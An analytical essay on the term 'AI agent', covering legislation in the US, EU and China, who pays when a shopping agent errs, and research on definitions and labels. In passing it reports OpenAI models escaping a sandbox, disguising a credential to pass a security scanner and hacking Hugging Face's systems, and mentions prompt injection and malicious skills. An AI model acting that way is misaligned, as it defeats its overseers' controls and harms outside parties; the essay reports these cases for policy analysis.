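*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to "frontier models" and "frontier labs" but never to agents. Jacobs gave as a reason for acting that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". This suggests that the bill was a response to events like the Hugging Face attack rather than to the popularity of the word "agent".

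The liability proposal would fit that attack well, since Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. It is a poor fit for the filter purchase, because the user chose to use the agent and the only outsider, the shop, got paid. Someone whose card the agent had used by mistake would probably have a much better claim.

These bills also focus on the companies that build the most powerful models, but many agents come from companies that rent a model and add tools. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that a draft circulated in the House in June left most such deployers outside its direct scope. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed a package of bills that covers consumer AI agents, according to the newsletter The Framework (2026), which brings it closer to the shopping example.

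Two California laws already cover what agents do, though neither uses the word "agent". SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model acting without meaningful human oversight causes severe enough damage through conduct that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company sued over harm from its AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

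### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before most agent products existed, and the original text does not mention AI agents. It defines an AI system as one that is designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers shopping agents and many chatbots.

The Act can reach an agent in three main ways.

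- Through the model: companies that provide general-purpose models must document them and give information to businesses that build on them. The most powerful models carry extra duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents. When deciding which models belong in this group, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.
- Through the use: an agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness falls under the rules for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and record-keeping. A company that takes a general-purpose product and puts it to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties itself.
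- Through contact with people: someone dealing directly with an AI system must generally be told so, unless it is obvious.

An agent that buys household goods is not high-risk under the Act, but the same software might be if an employer used it to choose whom to interview. Classifying software by its use avoids having to decide how agentic it is. This is harder to do for an agent sold for almost any purpose, because its maker may not know what customers will ask it to do.

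The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models includes loss of control among the risks that makers of the most powerful models should assess. The European Commission also published guidelines on transparency in July 2026. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has used the newer term "agentic AI" in a note on such systems and data protection, listed in Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

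The legal scholar Saloustrou (2025) doubts that the Act is enough. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) summarizes her as arguing that the Act has trouble with systems that make decisions beyond predefined limits, that it is vague about what counts as an agent, and that complex autonomous behavior is hard to monitor. The vagueness seems the least serious of these problems, because the Act's duties do not depend on a system being an agent. Monitoring would still be difficult even if the Act defined agents perfectly.

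### China's plans

China has used the word "agent" mainly to promote adoption. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set a target for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. The government issued a policy specifically on agents in 2026. Such policies can strongly influence officials and companies, but an adoption target does not give customers a legal claim against anyone.

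China has no general AI law yet, although the State Council put one on its legislative agenda in 2023. The country's binding rules cover particular services, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, which place duties on companies whose services generate text, images or other content for the public. These measures could cover an agent that writes to its users, but they were not written with agents' purchases in mind.

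The Chinese term for an AI agent, *zhinengti*, means roughly "intelligent entity". Chinese law uses a different word, *daili*, for acting on someone else's behalf, so Chinese officials can write about AI agents without suggesting that the software is an agent in the legal sense.

### Who pays for the wrong filters?

The user would first have to deal with the shop, and older laws on electronic contracts make it hard to argue that no sale took place. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts even if no person reviewed their actions. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond without a person's review. Its official commentary describes the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

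This definition dates from the agent boom of the 1990s, but it does not depend on what a seller calls the product. A "copilot" that ordered the filters by itself would qualify. If an "agent" only filled the basket and the user clicked "buy", that would be an ordinary purchase by the user.

Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act reaches much the same result but uses the term "automated message systems", which comes from a 2005 United Nations convention. China's e-commerce law refers to "automatic information systems" and binds the party that uses one to the resulting contract. The same rule developed with and without the word "agent", which suggests that the main cause was the need to make automated sales reliable.

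Singapore's highest court also considered bad trades made by software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at an exchange, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether the side that profited had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, most of the judges considered what its programmer had known. A shop that receives an ordinary-looking order for twelve filters has even less reason to suspect a mistake.

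The user's chance of sending the filters back depends more on consumer law than on AI policy.

| Jurisdiction | Official work on agents | New legal duty from it? | General right to return an online purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | IMDA's framework | no, voluntary | none |
| United States | NIST's standards program | no, voluntary | none under federal law |
| European Union | guidance, including the CNIL's note | no, it explains existing law | 14 days, with exceptions |
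| China | adoption targets and a 2026 policy | none from the targets | 7 days, with exceptions |

In Singapore and the United States, the user would normally depend on the shop's returns policy. A user in Europe or China could probably return the filters unopened without explaining how the mistake happened.

The bank that issued the card might not help. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but the user gave this agent permission to use the card, and the shop had no way to know about the $40 limit. Liability under payment laws generally depends on whether the cardholder authorized the payment, and this purchase was neither clearly authorized nor clearly unauthorized.

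The user's remaining option is a claim against the company that provided the agent. If the company had promised to get the user's approval before every purchase, the user would have a good argument that it broke its contract. Without such a promise, the terms of service might exclude the loss. California's AB 316 would remove one of the company's defenses, but the user would still need a legal basis for the claim. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not money spent on the wrong filters.

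### Two meanings in one literature

Researchers who write about governing agents disagree about what the word should mean. Raji and Bashir searched for work from 2020 to 2025 on the subject and narrowed more than 3,000 results to 21 peer-reviewed papers. They found two main approaches.

One group of papers defines agents by what they can do, such as pursuing complex goals, adapting to changes and working with little supervision. Several of these papers use "autonomy" in Russell and Norvig's sense, which depends on learning from experience, while others use it to mean that nobody is supervising the system. A shopping agent whose model never changes after release might have little autonomy in the first sense but a lot in the second. Thirteen of the 21 papers also list the ability to learn as a feature of agentic AI, so a law that copied their lists could exclude a dangerous agent because it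 does not learn.

The other group starts from the legal relationship in which an agent acts for a principal. Noam Kolt argues that this relationship becomes difficult when users cannot tell what information the software has, how much discretion they have given it, or whether it is serving their interests. Anat Lior would identify the principal by asking who was involved, who supervised the system and who could control it. There may be several principals, including the developer and the deployer, and she favors making them liable even if they were not careless.

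Hughes and colleagues go further and suggest limited legal personhood, so that agents could make contracts and be responsible for their own conduct. Lior rejects this. An agent's legal responsibility would do little for the user with twelve useless filters unless the agent also had money or insurance. O'Keefe and colleagues take a position in between, proposing that agents have a legal duty to refuse illegal orders without becoming legal persons.

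Raji and Bashir note that this second approach draws almost entirely on common law, the tradition of England and the United States. It is therefore less useful in China and most of the European Union, which have civil law systems.

### Rules for agents or rules for actions?

Raji and Bashir want rules designed for agents. They regard existing privacy laws as an interim measure because these laws focus mostly on how companies collect information, while agents can store it and later use it for something else. For example, a shopping agent might read a user's email to find the model number of a tap, then use what it learned there in later purchases. They also cite Bent's warning that a bad definition could lead policymakers to the wrong rules. Navaie, whose work they reviewed, argues that engineers can apply existing privacy laws to agents, and has developed a toolkit to help them.

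A separate category for agents makes some problems easier to notice. IMDA points out that login systems are usually designed around one person with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may act for several people or start other agents to do part of its work. A regulator thinking only about chatbots might never ask how authority passes from a user to an agent and then to a second agent. Businesses may also be more likely to read a document called a framework for agentic AI than to work out which parts of a general law apply to their new product.

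The case for basing rules on functions and harms is stronger when the rules impose penalties. If only "agents" needed approval for payments, a company could try to avoid the rule by calling its product an assistant or arguing that its workflow was not agentic enough. OpenAI had a similar problem with its own safety rules, which were easier to apply once they covered any use of a model "with tools". Older laws have also worked for new products. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

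Function-based rules can still leave gaps, such as the uncertainty over authorized payments. A payment law could close that gap without defining an agent, by requiring the provider of any software that spends a customer's money to respect the customer's limit and refund anything spent above it.

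## Does the word mislead?

"Agent" probably misleads some people, but nobody has measured how many or how badly. In the few experiments that come close to measuring this, describing an AI system differently sometimes changed whom people blamed but had little or no effect on trust.

The word's critics also want different things. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) recommends plainer descriptions when researchers speak to the public. Bent would keep "agent" but restrict it. Botti, who works on multi-agent systems, thinks "agent" has always been fine and objects to "agentic".

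### Two meanings at once

Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, as "mouth" does for a river and a person. It is usually harmless, but LaCroix and colleagues call it "strategic" when speakers gain from conveying two meanings while being able to deny one. They compare this to insinuation. When George W. Bush criticized the Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision on slavery, he hinted, without saying so, that he would also be willing to overturn its abortion ruling, *Roe v. Wade*.

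They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version of this that uses technical terms. A speaker uses a redefined word in a way that brings its familiar meaning to mind, and can fall back on the technical definition when challenged. Applied to agents, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In everyday speech, an agent deliberates, has intentions and may be morally responsible.
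2. In technical use, an agent can be just a program that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps in a loop.
3. Companies describe their products in ways that suggest the first meaning, and can retreat to the second if someone objects.
4. The public will predictably hear the first meaning, and companies gain attention and investment as a result.
5. People who keep using the word are therefore responsible for the misunderstanding, even if they never intended it. Scare quotes and footnotes do not excuse them.

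Their main example is Google's description of agents as software that shows "reasoning, planning, and memory" and has some autonomy to make decisions.

The first premise leaves out the other everyday meaning of "agent", someone who acts for a client, and Google also describes its agents as working "on behalf of users". A customer who pictures a travel agent will expect the software to book a trip, not to have free will. But even this customer may expect a lot, including loyalty and good judgment.

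Another position lies between the first two premises. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* describes an account by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, in which software can be an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi later described AI as "agency without intelligence". A company that uses "agent" in this sense does not need to fall back on a weaker meaning when challenged, although few of its customers will know the definition.

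The fourth premise is a claim about what people think and how markets behave, and LaCroix and colleagues support it with quotations and headlines. They did not ask readers what they took "agent" to mean, or compare how much money companies raised with and without the word. One of their headlines, "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?", is a reasonable question that courts and lawmakers have not fully answered, so it is weak evidence that anyone was misled.

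They also argue that exaggerated hopes and exaggerated fears of AI both serve to generate hype and accumulate capital. This doesn't fit the early history of "agentic" very well, because Carlsmith and Chan's group, who weren't selling agentic systems, used the word to warn about them.

### Is it only relabeling?

LaCroix and colleagues make the stronger claim that an "agentic" system is simply a model calling tools in a loop. They attribute its apparent initiative to repeated model calls inside well-established designs. Most of what is new, in their view, is the label "agentic", applied to these designs with "minimal additional engineering".

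This fairly describes some products. In January 2025, Salesforce renamed its copilot an agent on users' screens without changing what it did. The loop is also old, and textbooks described it in the 1990s.

The loop of repeated calls to a model changed little between 2023 and 2026, but the results changed greatly. The 2023 agent told to improve its own code only passed the instruction along, while OpenAI's long-running model of 2026 worked for an hour to get out of its sandbox. The loop alone therefore can't explain the later model's initiative. The difference came mostly from better models and from training them on long tasks, which took a great deal of engineering.

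LaCroix and colleagues presented their paper in June 2026. The next month, OpenAI's models broke into part of the systems at Hugging Face, where Luccioni works. The attack showed that the software could pursue a goal through many steps that nobody had specified, which is a large part of what people ordinarily mean by acting. It is not evidence that the models had intentions in the human sense, or that they rather than OpenAI were responsible for the attack.

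Literal descriptions can mislead too, by understating what a system does. LaCroix and colleagues provide a table of plainer wordings for researchers who talk to journalists and policymakers. They describe an "agent" well, as a model "wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy". But they describe "scheming" as "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives", which leaves out actions, such as when OpenAI's model disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

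They also revive a test that the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed in the 1970s. He complained that programmers who gave parts of their programs names like GOAL and UNDERSTAND were assuming what they were supposed to show. He suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the program understood something. Many of the products sold as agents in 2024 would have failed this test, but the 2026 model passes a version of it, because its escape from the sandbox didn't depend on what it was called.

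### Bent's stricter definition

Bent worries more about researchers than about the public. She points to two papers from the same AI conference with "agents" in their titles. One describes connecting several language models to make medical decisions, and the other describes training programs by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Designers of agent benchmarks also make different assumptions about what an agent is, so results from different benchmarks are hard to compare. She expects the confusion to spread to policy. Her paper repeats the 1995 warning that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

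Her remedy has two parts. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three minimum requirements. Bent rules out simple chatbots herself but does not classify fixed workflows or coding agents. Her criteria suggest these answers:

| Requirement | Chatbot without tools | Fixed workflow that books meetings | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes lasting, observable changes to its environment | no | yes, it sends invitations | yes, it edits files |
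| It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to the environment | no | no, the programmer did the planning | yes |
| It keeps an updated record of the environment that affects its decisions and lasts between interactions | usually not | barely | yes, if it keeps notes or saved plans |
| Agent? | no | no | yes |

The last requirement is ambiguous for coding agents. If an "interaction" is a single tool call, they meet it easily. If it is a whole session, an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one might not meet it, however capable it is. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details of each system.

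Systems that pass are then rated on five dimensions, each with a threshold, intermediate and advanced level. A typical coding agent might score as follows:

- Environmental interaction: intermediate or advanced, because it can combine tools in ways that nobody laid out beforehand.
- Goal complexity: intermediate. It can handle several connected subgoals, but the user sets the main one.
- Temporal coherence, or keeping track of things over time: intermediate. It can follow a plan saved in a file, but may forget a decision it made hours earlier.
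- Learning and adaptation: threshold at most, since using the agent does not normally change the model inside it.
- Autonomy: intermediate or advanced, because it can often diagnose an error and recover without help.

Bent treats learning as a matter of degree, which is more informative than a simple yes or no. A dangerous agent that failed to learn would therefore still fall under her definition.

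The minimum requirements are harder to apply to products already in use. Most teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had fixed the order of their agents' main steps. Whether those systems are agents under Bent's definition depends on how much planning the model does within each step, which a buyer would have trouble finding out. Bent acknowledges that researchers still need to develop measurements for her thresholds.

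Her scheme is also a poor guide to danger. She counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, while a fixed workflow that sends a million customers the wrong bill would probably not qualify. None of the five dimensions directly measures what a system has permission to access or change. Whether an agent can use a credit card may matter more to a regulator than whether its temporal coherence is intermediate or advanced.

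Richard Whitt, of the GLIA Foundation, proposed the term "agentiality" for the degree to which a system is actually authorized to represent its user. Bent cites it as an example of definitions that policymakers are adopting before researchers have agreed on one, but it could help here. Authorization was the main difficulty in the case of the unwanted water filters, and Bent's own dimensions leave it out.

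New terms can add to the confusion. Bent says she is introducing "agenticness" for the degree to which a system resembles an agent, but OpenAI had already defined the word differently in a 2023 white paper that she cites.

Bent considers the objection that a strict definition might exclude useful research, a concern similar to Ng's reason for preferring the adjective "agentic". She replies that her dimensions still allow many kinds of agents, and that researchers can adopt them voluntarily. This makes the proposal easy to accept but unlikely to stop a company from calling a chatbot an agent.

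### The research behind the label

Botti complains that the term "agentic AI" makes old ideas look new. He cites an IBM article that calls agentic AI the framework and AI agents its building blocks. IBM's example is a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. Researchers have called this a multi-agent system for decades. Botti fears that developers who don't know the older name will miss the research and repeat its mistakes.

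Botti lists much that newcomers may have missed. Whether it would have helped them varies from case to case, and he does not test any of it.

The first loss is a set of languages for communication between agents. From about 1990, a project funded by the US Defense Department separated three problems: how to write down knowledge, how to agree on what the terms mean, and how to mark the purpose of a message. One result was KQML, a language that lets an agent signal whether it is asking a question or supplying information. The standards body FIPA began publishing similar rules in 1996.

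Today's agents usually write to one another in ordinary language. Botti accepts this for prototypes but expects misunderstandings and wasted words as systems grow. He may be right about large systems, but the old agent languages required agents to share a vocabulary. That problem worried Nwana and Ndumu most, and language models mostly avoid it. Marking a message as "information" would not stop prompt injection, because a model that reads the message could still follow a command inside it.

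The belief-desire-intention design, another product of this research, might have been more useful to the developers of 2023. Such an agent records its beliefs, its desires and the goals it has committed to. It pursues a goal until it succeeds, finds the goal impossible or has something more important to do. A rule like this might have stopped the chain of agents that kept passing on the same instruction, though it would not have given any of them a better plan.

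Researchers had also studied negotiation, reputation and "adjustable autonomy", in which control shifts between a person and the software. With reputation scores, OpenClaw users might have spotted some of the malicious skills, at least those from people with a bad record. Claude Code's auto mode resembles adjustable autonomy, since it goes back to asking the user after blocking several actions. Anthropic supported that design with its own experiments, and it is hard to say whether it would have arrived at the design sooner by using the older work.

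Botti acknowledges how much language models added. An older agent typically chose from a fixed library of plans, while a language model can break almost any request into steps. He also welcomes how quickly developers now produce tools for building agents. He wants to combine the old methods with the new models. His argument is strongest for systems in which many agents with different owners have to cooperate, but few such systems are in ordinary use yet.

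The word "agent" may even make the older research easier to find. A developer who searches for "agent communication" will soon come across work that a search for "copilot" would probably miss.

### Experiments on labels

Few experiments have tested how the word "agent" affects people, and most of them changed more than one word. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) has the closest comparison of "tool" and "agent". Online participants read about a picture made with AI. Some read that an artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was an artist acting for itself. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

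Participants who read about the AI artist gave the AI more responsibility and the human artist less. They also gave more to the technologist who created the learning algorithm. Judging from the published statistics, these differences were modest, at about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The effects were larger, about 0.5 to 0.6, when participants divided the award or fine among the people involved.

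LaCroix and colleagues argue that calling systems agents spreads out accountability and protects powerful companies. The experiment by Epstein and colleagues supports only part of that argument. Blame shifted from the person using the AI toward the one who built it, which a company that sells agents might not welcome. Epstein and colleagues caution that they changed the humanlike language and the described behavior at once, so the word "agent" may not have caused the shift.

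*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment (2026)* suggests that behavior strongly affects whom people blame. In scenarios where one party gave instructions and the other carried out a hack, participants put more blame on the one that did the hacking, whether it was the person or the AI.

A more realistic experiment tested the label "AI employee". In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 813 human resources and finance managers to look for errors in draft documents. Some managers were told that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others were told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee. The drafts were the same in every group.

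On average, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Results differed among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational charts, a group that made up 23% of the people in an earlier survey. The table compares the two AI labels for this group. The accuracy score, from 0 to 1, combines how many errors managers found with how often their corrections were justified.

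| Managers with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | Estimated change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.44 | down 0.07 |
| Asked for another review when unnecessary requests carried a penalty | 50% | up 22 points |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | down 9 points |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | up 8 points |

These managers checked less well and more often wanted someone else to check again. In an interview, Emma Wiles compared the effect to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves for their spreadsheet mistakes, but with the name they might start to think Steve had made them (HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*). One manager told the researchers that people ask about an AI agent named Kevin, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*).

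The finding is not yet firm. If the survey's 23% also holds for the experiment, only about 60 managers in this group saw each label. Companies that put AI on their charts also differ from others, though Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided managers by company size, industry or use of AI. The description of ALEX-3 included a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, so it suggested much more than the word "agent" does.

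Trust seems harder to change with words. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues showed 954 people pairs of invented AI products, one described in humanlike language and the other in plainer terms, and asked which they would trust more for themselves. Participants chose the product with the humanlike description 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

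One kind of humanlike language in this experiment used verbs such as "monitor" and "choose" to present the software as acting with some independence. People chose these descriptions about 55% of the time for recommendation systems and personal assistants, and about 47% of the time for self-driving vehicles and drones. People may like independent software when it manages their calendar but not when it drives a truck. But the recommendation systems and assistants also did well when described with a different kind of humanlike language, so the products themselves may explain the result.

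A more direct test of whether the word makes people careless would be to give people the same working software, call it an "agent" for some and an "assistant" for others, and record which permissions they grant. None of these experiments did this.

### The case for keeping the word

LaCroix and colleagues grant that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in reinforcement learning, robotics and decision theory, but argue that a word specialists agree on can still mislead everyone else. That is a good reason to explain the word in a product announcement, but a weaker reason to give it up in research, where a replacement would make decades of earlier work harder to find.

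The adjective "agentic" is useful because agency is a matter of degree, as Chan's group and Ng both recognized. "Autonomous" is the obvious alternative, but it already has at least two meanings in the same literature. More specific phrases, such as "uses tools", work better in safety rules but are less convenient for discussing a range of systems at once.

"Agent" may also be a useful warning. *Assistant or Actor? (2026)* points out that when software sends an email or changes a file, users have to judge whether it should have acted, as well as whether the result is correct. "Assistant" and "copilot" don't raise the first question as clearly. The EchoLeak flaw was in Microsoft's Copilot, and a security team that thought of Copilot as an agent would have had more reason to ask what it could read and send.

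There is no direct evidence that the word "agent" makes people more careful, and research on explicit warnings gives some reason to doubt it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence (2026)*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects reduced trust by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did little to reduce people's openness to the chatbot's advice. A label that only identified the chatbot as an AI made no detectable difference. If direct warnings have so little effect, one word in a product's name is unlikely to make many people more careful.
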